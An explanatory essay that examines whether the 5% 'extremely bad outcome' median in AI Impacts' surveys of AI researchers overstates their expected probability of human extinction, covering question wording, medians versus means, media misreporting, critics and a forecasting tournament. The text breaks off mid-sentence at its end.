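# Does the "extremely bad outcome" figure in AI Impacts' surveys overstate how much AI researchers expect extinction?

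## What did the surveys ask, and what did researchers answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of artificial intelligence researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about timing, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every job that people do. In one question, respondents divide 100% of probability among five long-run outcomes of very advanced AI, the worst of which is "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

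Respondents can count catastrophes short of extinction as "extremely bad" outcomes, so the 5% figure may overstate how likely researchers think extinction is, by an amount that depends on which outcomes they had in mind. People often repeat the figure as the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked separately about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

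### Who answered

AI Impacts invites only researchers who have recently published a paper at a leading AI venue. For the 2016 survey, it invited those with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied (21%).

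For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 randomly chosen authors from the 2021 meetings of the same two conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It reports 20,066 addresses and 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% after excluding 1,607 addresses that did not work.

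The wider pool does not seem to have changed the answers much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions. Their paper is the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. It was peer-reviewed and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

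Some critics object to the survey's response rates. The organisers tried to avoid over-representing people who already worry about AI. In a 2023 pilot, they offered payment to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the two groups, they offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace published in October 2025.

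To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave most questions only to random subsets of respondents, but everyone was asked about the five outcomes. In 2023, 2,704 people answered that question, or 97% of all respondents. In 2022, 559 people answered it, about three quarters of respondents, and only 73% of respondents finished that year's survey.

### The five outcomes

The question depends on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts says exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents leave aside tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. Grace and colleagues chose a stricter standard for 2016 than an earlier survey, which had asked about machines that could do most human professions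 as well as a typical person. Respondents' combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061 in the first wave, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third.

For the question about consequences, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". It then asked "how positive or negative" they expected the "overall impact of this" on humanity to be "in the long run". They answered by giving a probability to each of five kinds of impact, and the five probabilities had to add up to 100%. The options and the median answers were:

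| Kind of impact | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These numbers are all conditional on the opening assumption that HLMI will exist. If a researcher thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing and puts 5% on the worst outcome if it does, their probability of reaching that outcome through HLMI is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. The question doesn't cover catastrophes caused by weaker AI, so the researcher's total probability of a catastrophe from AI could be higher than 5%.

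"In the long run" has no end date. One respondent may have pictured the next century and another the next ten thousand years, so nobody can compare their answers directly with a forecast for a fixed date such as 2100. Respondents also had to judge the "overall" effect by weighing good against bad, so they could reasonably choose "on balance good" for a future in which much larger benefits followed a terrible but temporary disaster.

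The dispute, though, is mostly about the "e.g." in the label, which makes extinction only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. AI Impacts didn't tell respondents how many deaths, or how permanent a harm, would make an outcome "extremely bad" rather than "on balance bad". One researcher might count only extinction, while another might also count a permanent dictatorship, or a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest in ruins. Both could answer 5%, and the data wouldn't show the difference. Likewise, rapid growth in flourishing is only an example of an "extremely good" outcome, so the 10% median for that category is not a forecast of such growth specifically.

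Extinction is the only example given, so a respondent may still infer that the category is for outcomes of that scale. But the next option up, "on balance bad", is mild. Neither label fits well for a disaster that is far worse than mildly bad but far short of extinction, and we can't tell from the wording alone which one a respondent would pick.

### What a median of 5% means

The columns in the table add up to 80%, 60% and 75%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. This is because the table shows medians, which don't have to add up to 100%. The median for an outcome is the middle answer when all the answers for that outcome are sorted from lowest to highest, so the medians for different outcomes can come from different respondents. Means, or ordinary averages, do add up to 100%, and in 2023 they were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, from best outcome to worst.

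A small invented example shows how the two measures come apart. Suppose five researchers give the "extremely bad" outcome 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The median is the third answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 70, divided by five, which is 14%. Now suppose the most worried of them comes down from 54% to 29%. The mean drops to 9%, and the median stays where it was. These happen to be the medians and means of the 2022 and 2023 waves:

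| Wave | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" | Gave it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 9% | – |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 2016 mean comes from AI Impacts' charts comparing the 2016 and 2022 answers. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome a 0% chance, while nearly half gave it at least 10%. The 5% figure is therefore the median of widely spread answers and doesn't reflect a consensus.

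The 5% is a degree of belief, not the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. In the first version of the invented example, four of the five researchers think an extremely bad outcome is unlikely and the fifth gives it 54%, but neither fact can be read from the median. Grace warned against the same confusion in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), adding that the mistaken reading would be much less alarming than the correct one. As a rough head count, if "expecting" an outcome means giving it at least even odds, 3% of respondents expected an extremely bad one in 2016 and 9% did in 2022.

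The growth of that group helps explain why the mean rose between those two waves while the median stayed the same. The unchanged median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The middle respondent was therefore among the fifth or so who answered between 5% and just under 10%, most of them presumably at exactly 5%. Several percent of the sample could have moved above or below that range without changing the median. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and a slightly larger share would have doubled the median.

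The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more also fell, so a few extreme answers did not cause the drop. Grace and colleagues describe it as part of a slight move away from both ends of the scale. Answers for "extremely good" had changed more in the earlier period, when the median fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to the "extremely bad" category. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". Almost two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes. The typical respondent therefore expected things to go fairly well but did not rule out that they would go terribly.

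Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on the answers. This holds when seniority is measured by citations. Of respondents with 10,000 citations or more, 56% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of the whole sample. Years in the field make a larger, though still modest, difference. In the breakdown that AI Impacts published for 2023, the share is 54% for people with at least five years in their current field, 51% for those with at least ten and 48% for those with at least twenty. Since fewer than half of the last group gave 5% or more, their median must be below the 5% that people quote.

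Grace still listed the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts has since published them under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The announcement doesn't include a figure for the "extremely bad" category, and the disputed 5% comes from the three earlier waves.

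## How did "extremely bad" come to be reported as extinction, and what do critics object to?

Most public claims about the surveys take one of two forms. In 2023, the common claim was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Since January 2024, the more common claim has been that researchers put the chance at 5%. Only some of these claims rest on the "extremely bad" category. Other writers used one of the separate extinction questions and left out the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

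### "Half of AI researchers"

Two results from the 2022 wave come close to this claim. On the five-outcome question, 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad". AI Impacts also asked a smaller group how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Of the 162 people who answered, 81 said 10% or more, according to Sundin's (2023) fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. The claim can't come from the more general question about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", because the median answer to that question was 5%.

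The claim spread further when Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology, made it a main argument in the Center for Humane Technology's talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023). Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the centre, told their audience that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction from people's "inability to control AI". That phrase shows that they were using the control question, not the "extremely bad" category, and they dropped disempowerment from it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, the speaker compared the situation to boarding a plane when half its engineers see a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

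Harris and Raskin also wrote a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), published on 24 March 2023. The essay includes the missing words, "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)", but it opens with the plane again, and this time the crash kills everyone on board. That comparison fits extinction but not disempowerment, in which people survive.

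The essay also makes other errors. It says that "over 700" researchers answered the question, but that is roughly how many took part in the whole survey. It describes them as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts invited conference authors wherever they worked. It also leaves out the condition about losing control, so a reader would take the 10% to cover AI risk in general, for which the median was 5%.

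A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) made the claim twice in a *Time* article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He wrote that half of the field's researchers put the risk of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more, and compared this to astronomers' warnings about an asteroid. Both times he linked to AI Impacts' page of 2022 results without naming a question. Sundin assumes he meant the control question, in which case Tegmark left out two parts of it, the loss of control and the disempowerment. He could equally have rounded up the 48% from the five-outcome question and treated extinction, its one example of an "extremely bad" outcome, as the whole category. His is the only one of these three well-known claims that may rest on the "extremely bad" figure.

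### "A 5% chance of extinction"

AI Impacts itself helped spread the second claim. When it released the 2023 results in January 2024, it headed its press release "Median AI expert says 5% chance of human extinction". The median was 5% for the "extremely bad" category and for two of the three separate extinction questions, but none of the four questions was about extinction alone. AI Impacts was more careful in a blog summary of the same results, where it wrote "human extinction or similar" and explained that it was drawing on four questions, one of them about the overall value of the future.

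Many headlines were closer to the press release. Grace's list of press coverage, *Media*, includes *New Scientist*'s "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists" and similar headlines from *Semafor* and *Business Insider*. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That matches none of the survey questions, since the one about losing control had a median of 10%.

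In the paper's abstract, Grace and colleagues state that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". A passage from the body of the paper, quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, shows that the 38% is the share for the "extremely bad" category and that the higher figures came from the separate questions. Someone who reads only the abstract would not know that the range combines these results, or that "as bad as human extinction" is the paper's paraphrase of a vaguer label.

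The shortened version still appears in academic writing. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of AI dangers, gives the survey's result as a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years" and cites Wikipedia among its sources. The figure comes from the version of the separate question with a hundred-year limit, and the review again leaves out disempowerment. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, quotes the general question in full and describes its subject as "extinction or severe disempowerment". Estimates outside these surveys can be ambiguous too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when people estimate the chance of "doom" from AI, some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

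### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to reading the "extremely bad" figure as extinction is a short argument:

1. The category includes extinction and lesser disasters.
2. Some respondents had lesser disasters in mind when they gave it a probability.
3. So the probability they gave it is only an upper bound on their probability of extinction.

For any one respondent,

P(extremely bad) = P(extinction) + P(other outcomes the respondent counts as extremely bad).

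The last term can't be negative, so the wording of the option alone makes the figure an upper bound on respondents' probability of extinction. How far below the bound that probability lies depends on what they had in mind. If nobody was thinking of lesser disasters, the last term would be zero and calling the figure "extinction" wouldn't mislead. All three probabilities assume that HLMI will exist.

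The same bound holds for the median. If some answers go down and none go up, the median can't rise, but it may stay the same. Take the five invented researchers from earlier, who gave the category 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54%. Suppose the two most worried researchers had lesser disasters in mind for half of their probability, so that their chances of extinction are 5% and 27%. The mean drops from 14% to 7.6%, but the median is still 5%. If instead only the middle researcher was thinking this way, the median falls to 2.5% and the mean hardly changes. The effect on the 5% figure therefore depends on how many of the respondents who were thinking of lesser disasters gave answers near the middle.

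A modest version of the objection is that the figure has the wrong label, because the question gives extinction only as an example ("e.g."). This objection needs no evidence about what respondents were thinking, and Katja Grace has largely accepted it. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she had added questions that mention extinction more directly. In the 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, she wrote that if many participants had other catastrophes in mind, simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead people. She suggested that "extremely bad outcome" and "extinction" may even bring different causes to mind, so a reader who hears "extinction" could be wrong about what researchers fear as well as how much they fear it.

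A much stronger version of the objection is that researchers' true figure for extinction is far lower, perhaps 1% or less. The ambiguous label doesn't show this, because a typical respondent could have meant extinction by all five percentage points or by almost none of them. A critic would need evidence of how respondents divided the category. The best evidence would come from asking the same people for both probabilities, or from asking them to split their answer into extinction and everything else. Surveying separate random samples of the same population, with one group asked about literal extinction alone, could also give a fair estimate of the gap. Comments in which respondents mention other dangers would suggest that some counted outcomes other than extinction, but they wouldn't show how large the gap is.

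In an online discussion of the 2022 results, one commenter thought that an "extremely bad outcome" was probably equivalent to a billion or more people dying, and asked whether nearly half of those working in green technology would give climate change a 10% chance of killing that many. A billion people is about an eighth of humanity, so a respondent who read the label this way could consistently give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance and extinction a 1% chance. But the same commenter put the chance of extinction before 2050 at about 7%, so evidence that respondents read the label broadly would not by itself show that they thought extinction unlikely. Someone else replied that AI Impacts had put the question to other respondents in different words, and that their answers suggested "extremely bad" was roughly equivalent to extinction. Grace had drawn much the same inference from the questions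 she added.

### What the critics say

The critics most often quoted against the surveys make other arguments, though some of these bear on the "extremely bad" label. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that "disempowerment of the human species" was vague and that no time frame was given. She was criticizing the two separate questions from 2022, not the "extremely bad" category. If she is right about "disempowerment", the answers to those questions are also only upper bounds on extinction, and nobody can say exactly what else they include. Her objection about time is weaker for the 2023 survey, which included a version limited to the next hundred years.

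Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected to speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and to unclear assumptions about what the AI could do and when. His main worry was that vague scenarios draw attention away from more urgent problems. Without a stated mechanism, the category is also harder to interpret, because respondents may have pictured very different outcomes.

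Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. That would be a reason to give the 5% little weight as a forecast even if every respondent had meant literal extinction. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that the subject should have "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else.

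Mathias Sundin and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the "half of AI researchers" claim. Mitchell pointed out, in a remark quoted by Techdirt, that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Sundin added that Harris and the others had picked the separate question with the higher median. He also cited the five-outcome question, on which 110 respondents in 2022 gave "extremely good" at least a 50% chance, while 50 gave "extremely bad" that much. He argued that, by the standards of the extinction headlines, one could equally report a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise.

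### The "4% response rate"

Sundin also objected to the low response rate, a criticism that has been repeated since. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers in 2022 and only 162 answered the control question, which he called a 4% response rate. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) puts the figure at 3%, apparently based on the 149 people who answered the general question, which isn't the question behind the "half" claim. It also reports that when the journalist Kara Swisher raised the small number of responses with Harris, he replied, "Don't trust one survey."

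Most respondents never saw the question, because AI Impacts gave it only to a random subset. The percentage gives the false impression that they saw it and refused to answer. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The response rate that matters for bias in 2022 is therefore the 17% for the whole survey. The small subset does make the result less precise. With 162 answers, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

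About 95% of those who answered any questions in 2023 reached the end of the survey, so few can have left because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 73% finished in 2022, so this is harder to rule out for that year. A larger concern is who responded at all. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to Scientific American that busy senior researchers are less likely to answer such invitations, and she criticised the organisers for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

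These criticisms concern whose opinions the survey measured, while the objection to the label concerns what those people meant. Better sampling could raise or lower the 5%, but it would not separate extinction from the other disasters in the category. AI Impacts could also have asked only about literal extinction and still have received answers from an unrepresentative group.

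## Do the separate extinction questions answer the objection?

The separate extinction questions answer part of the objection. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, researchers gave probabilities at least as high as those they gave for "extremely bad" outcomes. So there is no sign that the 5% would shrink if lesser disasters were left out. But these questions also cover futures in which people survive, so they don't measure how likely researchers think literal extinction is.

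### Three versions of the question

AI Impacts worded the separate questions broadly on purpose. Katja Grace explains in the FAQ from AI Impacts that the team cares about scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", whether or not every last person dies. All three versions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause or the time limit:

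- The general question asks about "future AI advances" causing this outcome.
- The control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The hundred-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random, near the end of the survey. In 2023 about half got the general question and about a quarter got each of the others. The means below come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues:

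| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that these shares of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. It should say "at least 10%", as their abstract does. The median answer to the control question was exactly 10%, so at most half of the answers can be above 10%, not 51%. The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose.

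The mean for the hundred-year question is only 1.8 percentage points below the mean for the general question, so respondents seem to think most of the danger falls within the next century. Few can have reached their answers by adding up small risks over thousands of years.

### What the authors infer from the answers

Grace and colleagues added the separate questions partly to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". The median answers were 5% or 10%, close to the 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace and colleagues write that this "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment. If so, lesser disasters make up only a small part of the category, and the objection is much weaker when the figure is described as "extinction or similar".

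Similar medians are weak evidence for this. Suppose five researchers answer the category question, and we could also see how much of each answer was for extinction-level outcomes, meaning extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 15.6% |
| Extinction-level part | 0% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.2% |

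The medians are identical, but about four fifths of the probability is for disasters short of extinction. Researchers D and E account for nearly all of it.

The means and the shares are more informative. In the example, two of the five researchers give the category at least 10%, but none gives that much to extinction-level outcomes. If respondents had been thinking like D and E, the separate questions should have produced a lower mean and fewer answers of 10% or more. In 2023, the general question instead produced a higher mean than the category (16.2% compared with 9%) and a larger share of answers of 10% or more (47% compared with 38%).

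### Why the higher answers are puzzling

If every extinction-level outcome is also extremely bad, then a consistent respondent must have

P(extinction-level) ≤ P(extremely bad).

If the objection is right, researchers should give extinction a lower probability than they give an "extremely bad outcome." The 2023 averages for extinction were higher, which neither side of the dispute predicts.

The 2023 gap of about seven percentage points is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the general question's mean is a little over one point. In 2022 the general question's mean was only 1.7 points above the category's 14%, and with 149 answers that could easily be chance. The control question's mean was well above the category's in both years.

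The gap also can't come from unworried people leaving before the end of the survey. In 2023, about 97% of respondents answered the category question and 95% answered one of the extinction questions. Even if everyone who left in between would have answered 0%, including them would have lowered the general question's mean by less than a percentage point. Dropouts could matter more in 2022, when far fewer people finished.

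The medians also differ for some groups. In the breakdowns by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions and 5% for the "extremely bad outcome" category. The medians were 9% and 5% for people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% on both measures for respondents from North America.

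### Five boxes or one

The most likely explanation is the form of the answer. For the "extremely bad" category, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which were neutral or good. Anyone who wanted to put 30% on the worst outcome had to take it from the other four, and so had to think about how things might go well. Each extinction question described only one outcome and had a single box for the answer. Someone with no firm view might also start from an even split and adjust, which would mean starting at 20% for each of five outcomes but at 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't.

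AI Impacts did not test this directly, which would have required giving one random group the five outcomes and another group a single box for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But other results from the survey show that wording can shift answers a good deal. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

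Two of the extinction questions provide an even closer parallel. One was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and the other was only about this happening because humans couldn't control AI. Answers to the second question should be no higher, since it describes a narrower event. But its median was twice as high in both waves, and in 2023 its mean was about three points higher. Both questions called for a single probability, neither assumed HLMI, and AI Impacts assigned them at random. Naming a cause seems to have raised the answers, perhaps because it made the danger easier to picture. Some people may also have thought the question was about what would happen *if* humans lost control.

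Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others that found a much larger effect outside the survey. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something so small. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would type 0% or 1%. That is a fair reply to the idea that researchers' real estimates are tiny, but a far smaller effect would be enough to produce a shift from 9% to 16%.

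The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents reached the extinction question at the end of a survey that took about 15 minutes, after answering others about the progress and effects of AI. That could have made them more worried. It could also have made the two sets of answers more alike, if people remembered their earlier number and tried to be consistent.

Question formats are hard to compare without a controlled test. The later Harvard study *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the general question, and its audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, but the study also lists the changed wording and the use of ranges instead of exact numbers among the likely reasons.

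### The assumption that HLMI will exist

Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist when they answered the category question, but not when they answered the extinction questions. For most respondents, this should make the puzzle harder to explain, because a researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist should give a lower probability without that assumption.

The exception is someone who sees a large danger from weaker AI. Their overall probability has two parts:

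P(extinction-level) = P(HLMI) × P(extinction-level if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(extinction-level if no HLMI).

Suppose a researcher's answers match the 2023 means, 9% for the "extremely bad" category and 16.2% for the general question, and the researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance of existing. Even if all of the 9% is for extinction-level outcomes, futures with HLMI contribute only 7.2 points (0.8 × 9%) to the 16.2%. The other 9 points have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to cause an extinction-level catastrophe in 45% of those.

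This is possible. If weaker AI wiped people out, nobody would be left to build HLMI, so that future would count as one without HLMI. But few researchers are likely to think weaker AI is this dangerous, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

### Disempowerment that isn't "extremely bad"

The inequality above also fails if some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad. AI Impacts did not define "disempowerment" beyond calling it permanent and severe. One respondent may picture enslavement, and another a comfortable life in a world run by machines. The second respondent could reasonably call that future "on balance bad", or even good if people were healthier and richer than they are now.

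This would undermine the authors' inference. Suppose a researcher gives a 1% chance to literal extinction, 9% to comfortable but permanent disempowerment and 4% to a terrible war that humanity survives. They answer 10% to the general question, which covers extinction and disempowerment. They answer 5% to the category question, because they count extinction and the war as extremely bad but not the disempowerment. The two answers share only the one percentage point for extinction, even though they look similar and the extinction question has the higher one. The other four points of the "extremely bad" answer are for a war that causes neither extinction nor disempowerment.

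Some evidence suggests that researchers worry less about losing control than about more familiar harms. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenario in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce people's role in decisions came near the bottom for "extreme concern", well below misinformation and authoritarian control. But respondents may have rated it low because they thought it was unlikely, at least within thirty years, and not because they thought it would be tolerable.

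None of these explanations easily accounts for the change between the two waves. The category's mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the general question's mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The formats and wording were the same in both years, so they can explain a steady gap but not a growing one. The small sample in 2022 may explain part of the growth. Still, we would expect the means to move together if both questions mostly measured fear of the same outcomes, so their divergence is a reason to doubt the authors' inference.

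The uncertainty about what the "extremely bad outcome" category contains doesn't affect the result of the general question, a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Anyone who wants a figure for that combined outcome can quote this median without relying on the category.

### Comparing each person's two answers

The averages don't show how each person answered the two questions. In 2023 nearly everyone answered both the category question and one of the extinction questions, so it should be possible to subtract one answer from the other for more than 2,500 people. Someone who gave 10% to the category and 2% to the general question would be answering as the objection supposes, but someone who gave 5% to the category and 20% to the general question would be either inconsistent or unwilling to call disempowerment extremely bad.

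Grace and colleagues report results only for groups, but they have made the anonymised data public. Tom Adamczewski has since written open-source code for working with the 2023 answers. AI Impacts announced the code in December 2024 in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Adamczewski's own report, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, is about when respondents expect AI to reach various milestones.

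The group results do set a minimum for how many people gave a higher probability on the general extinction question than for the "extremely bad outcome" category. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered at least 10% on the general question, and 38% gave the category at least 10%. So roughly 9% or more of respondents must have answered at least 10% on the general question and given the category less than 10%.

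The middle half of answers to the control question spanned 29 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents answered 29% or higher. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say that only one in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 25% or more. At least 15% or so of those who got the control question must therefore have put its narrower-sounding danger at 29% or higher but "extremely bad" outcomes as a whole below 25%.

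No similar calculation shows how many people gave a lower number for extinction than for an "extremely bad outcome". These respondents matter most to the objection, and counting them requires each person's answers to both questions. Even then, the difference in format would make the results harder to interpret, since a person who had lesser disasters in mind might give a higher number for extinction simply because that question had only one box to fill.

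### What AI Impacts conceded in 2025

Grace lists uncertainty about which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents imagine as one of the survey's most serious limitations in the FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She writes that it isn't clear how much of their probability they place on literal extinction rather than on severe disempowerment and other extremely bad scenarios, but that there is "some evidence that the fraction is low".

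This goes further than the paper, whose journal version appeared the same month. In it, Grace and colleagues present the three questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" and argue only that the category consists mostly of extinction *or* disempowerment. That could be true even if respondents put almost all of the probability on disempowerment.

Grace's evidence is informal. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she says that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other problems. She doesn't say how many comments there were. AI Impacts put open-ended questions only to a random subset of respondents. Also, a person who writes about one danger may still give another a high probability.

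Answers to the question about eleven scenarios support her second point. Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said this about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Either could lead to a catastrophe that someone might call extremely bad without expecting human extinction. But these ratings measure concern, so they can't show how much of the 5% each scenario accounts for.

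Grace argues that the distinction between extinction and similarly terrible outcomes is unimportant for many purposes. It does matter, though, to anyone who quotes the survey as a forecast of extinction. She doesn't estimate how low the fraction might be, and none of the questions in the 2022 and 2023 waves could provide an estimate.

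## How much of the risk that researchers report is literal extinction?

Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the risk that researchers report is literal extinction, if AI Impacts' respondents divide catastrophic risk between extinction and lesser outcomes as participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament did. That assumption is very uncertain, because the tournament involved far fewer people and most of them were not AI researchers. But its organisers asked about AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately, which AI Impacts doesn't do. Other surveys of researchers used the same ambiguous label as AI Impacts, counted outcomes well short of extinction as catastrophes, or asked about worries instead of probabilities.

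### A tournament with separate questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts on various global risks, including about thirty AI specialists, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them.

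Two of the questions were about AI. One asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The other asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which Karger and colleagues defined as a world population below 5,000. That is not quite literal extinction, but it is much closer than anything in ESPAI. A future in which billions of people live on under the control of machines wouldn't count. The median answers were:

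| Group | AI catastrophe, including extinction | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Since every extinction is also a catastrophe,

P(catastrophe short of extinction) = P(catastrophe) − P(extinction).

For the AI experts, that leaves about 9 percentage points for disasters with survivors, and for the superforecasters, about 1.75. These figures are approximate because the medians for two questions can come from different people. Still, both groups seem to have thought an AI catastrophe would most likely not cause extinction.

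The AI experts' extinction figure was eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The shares in the last column are much closer. So people who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is may still roughly agree on how much of that danger is extinction.

Applying those shares to ESPAI's 5% gives

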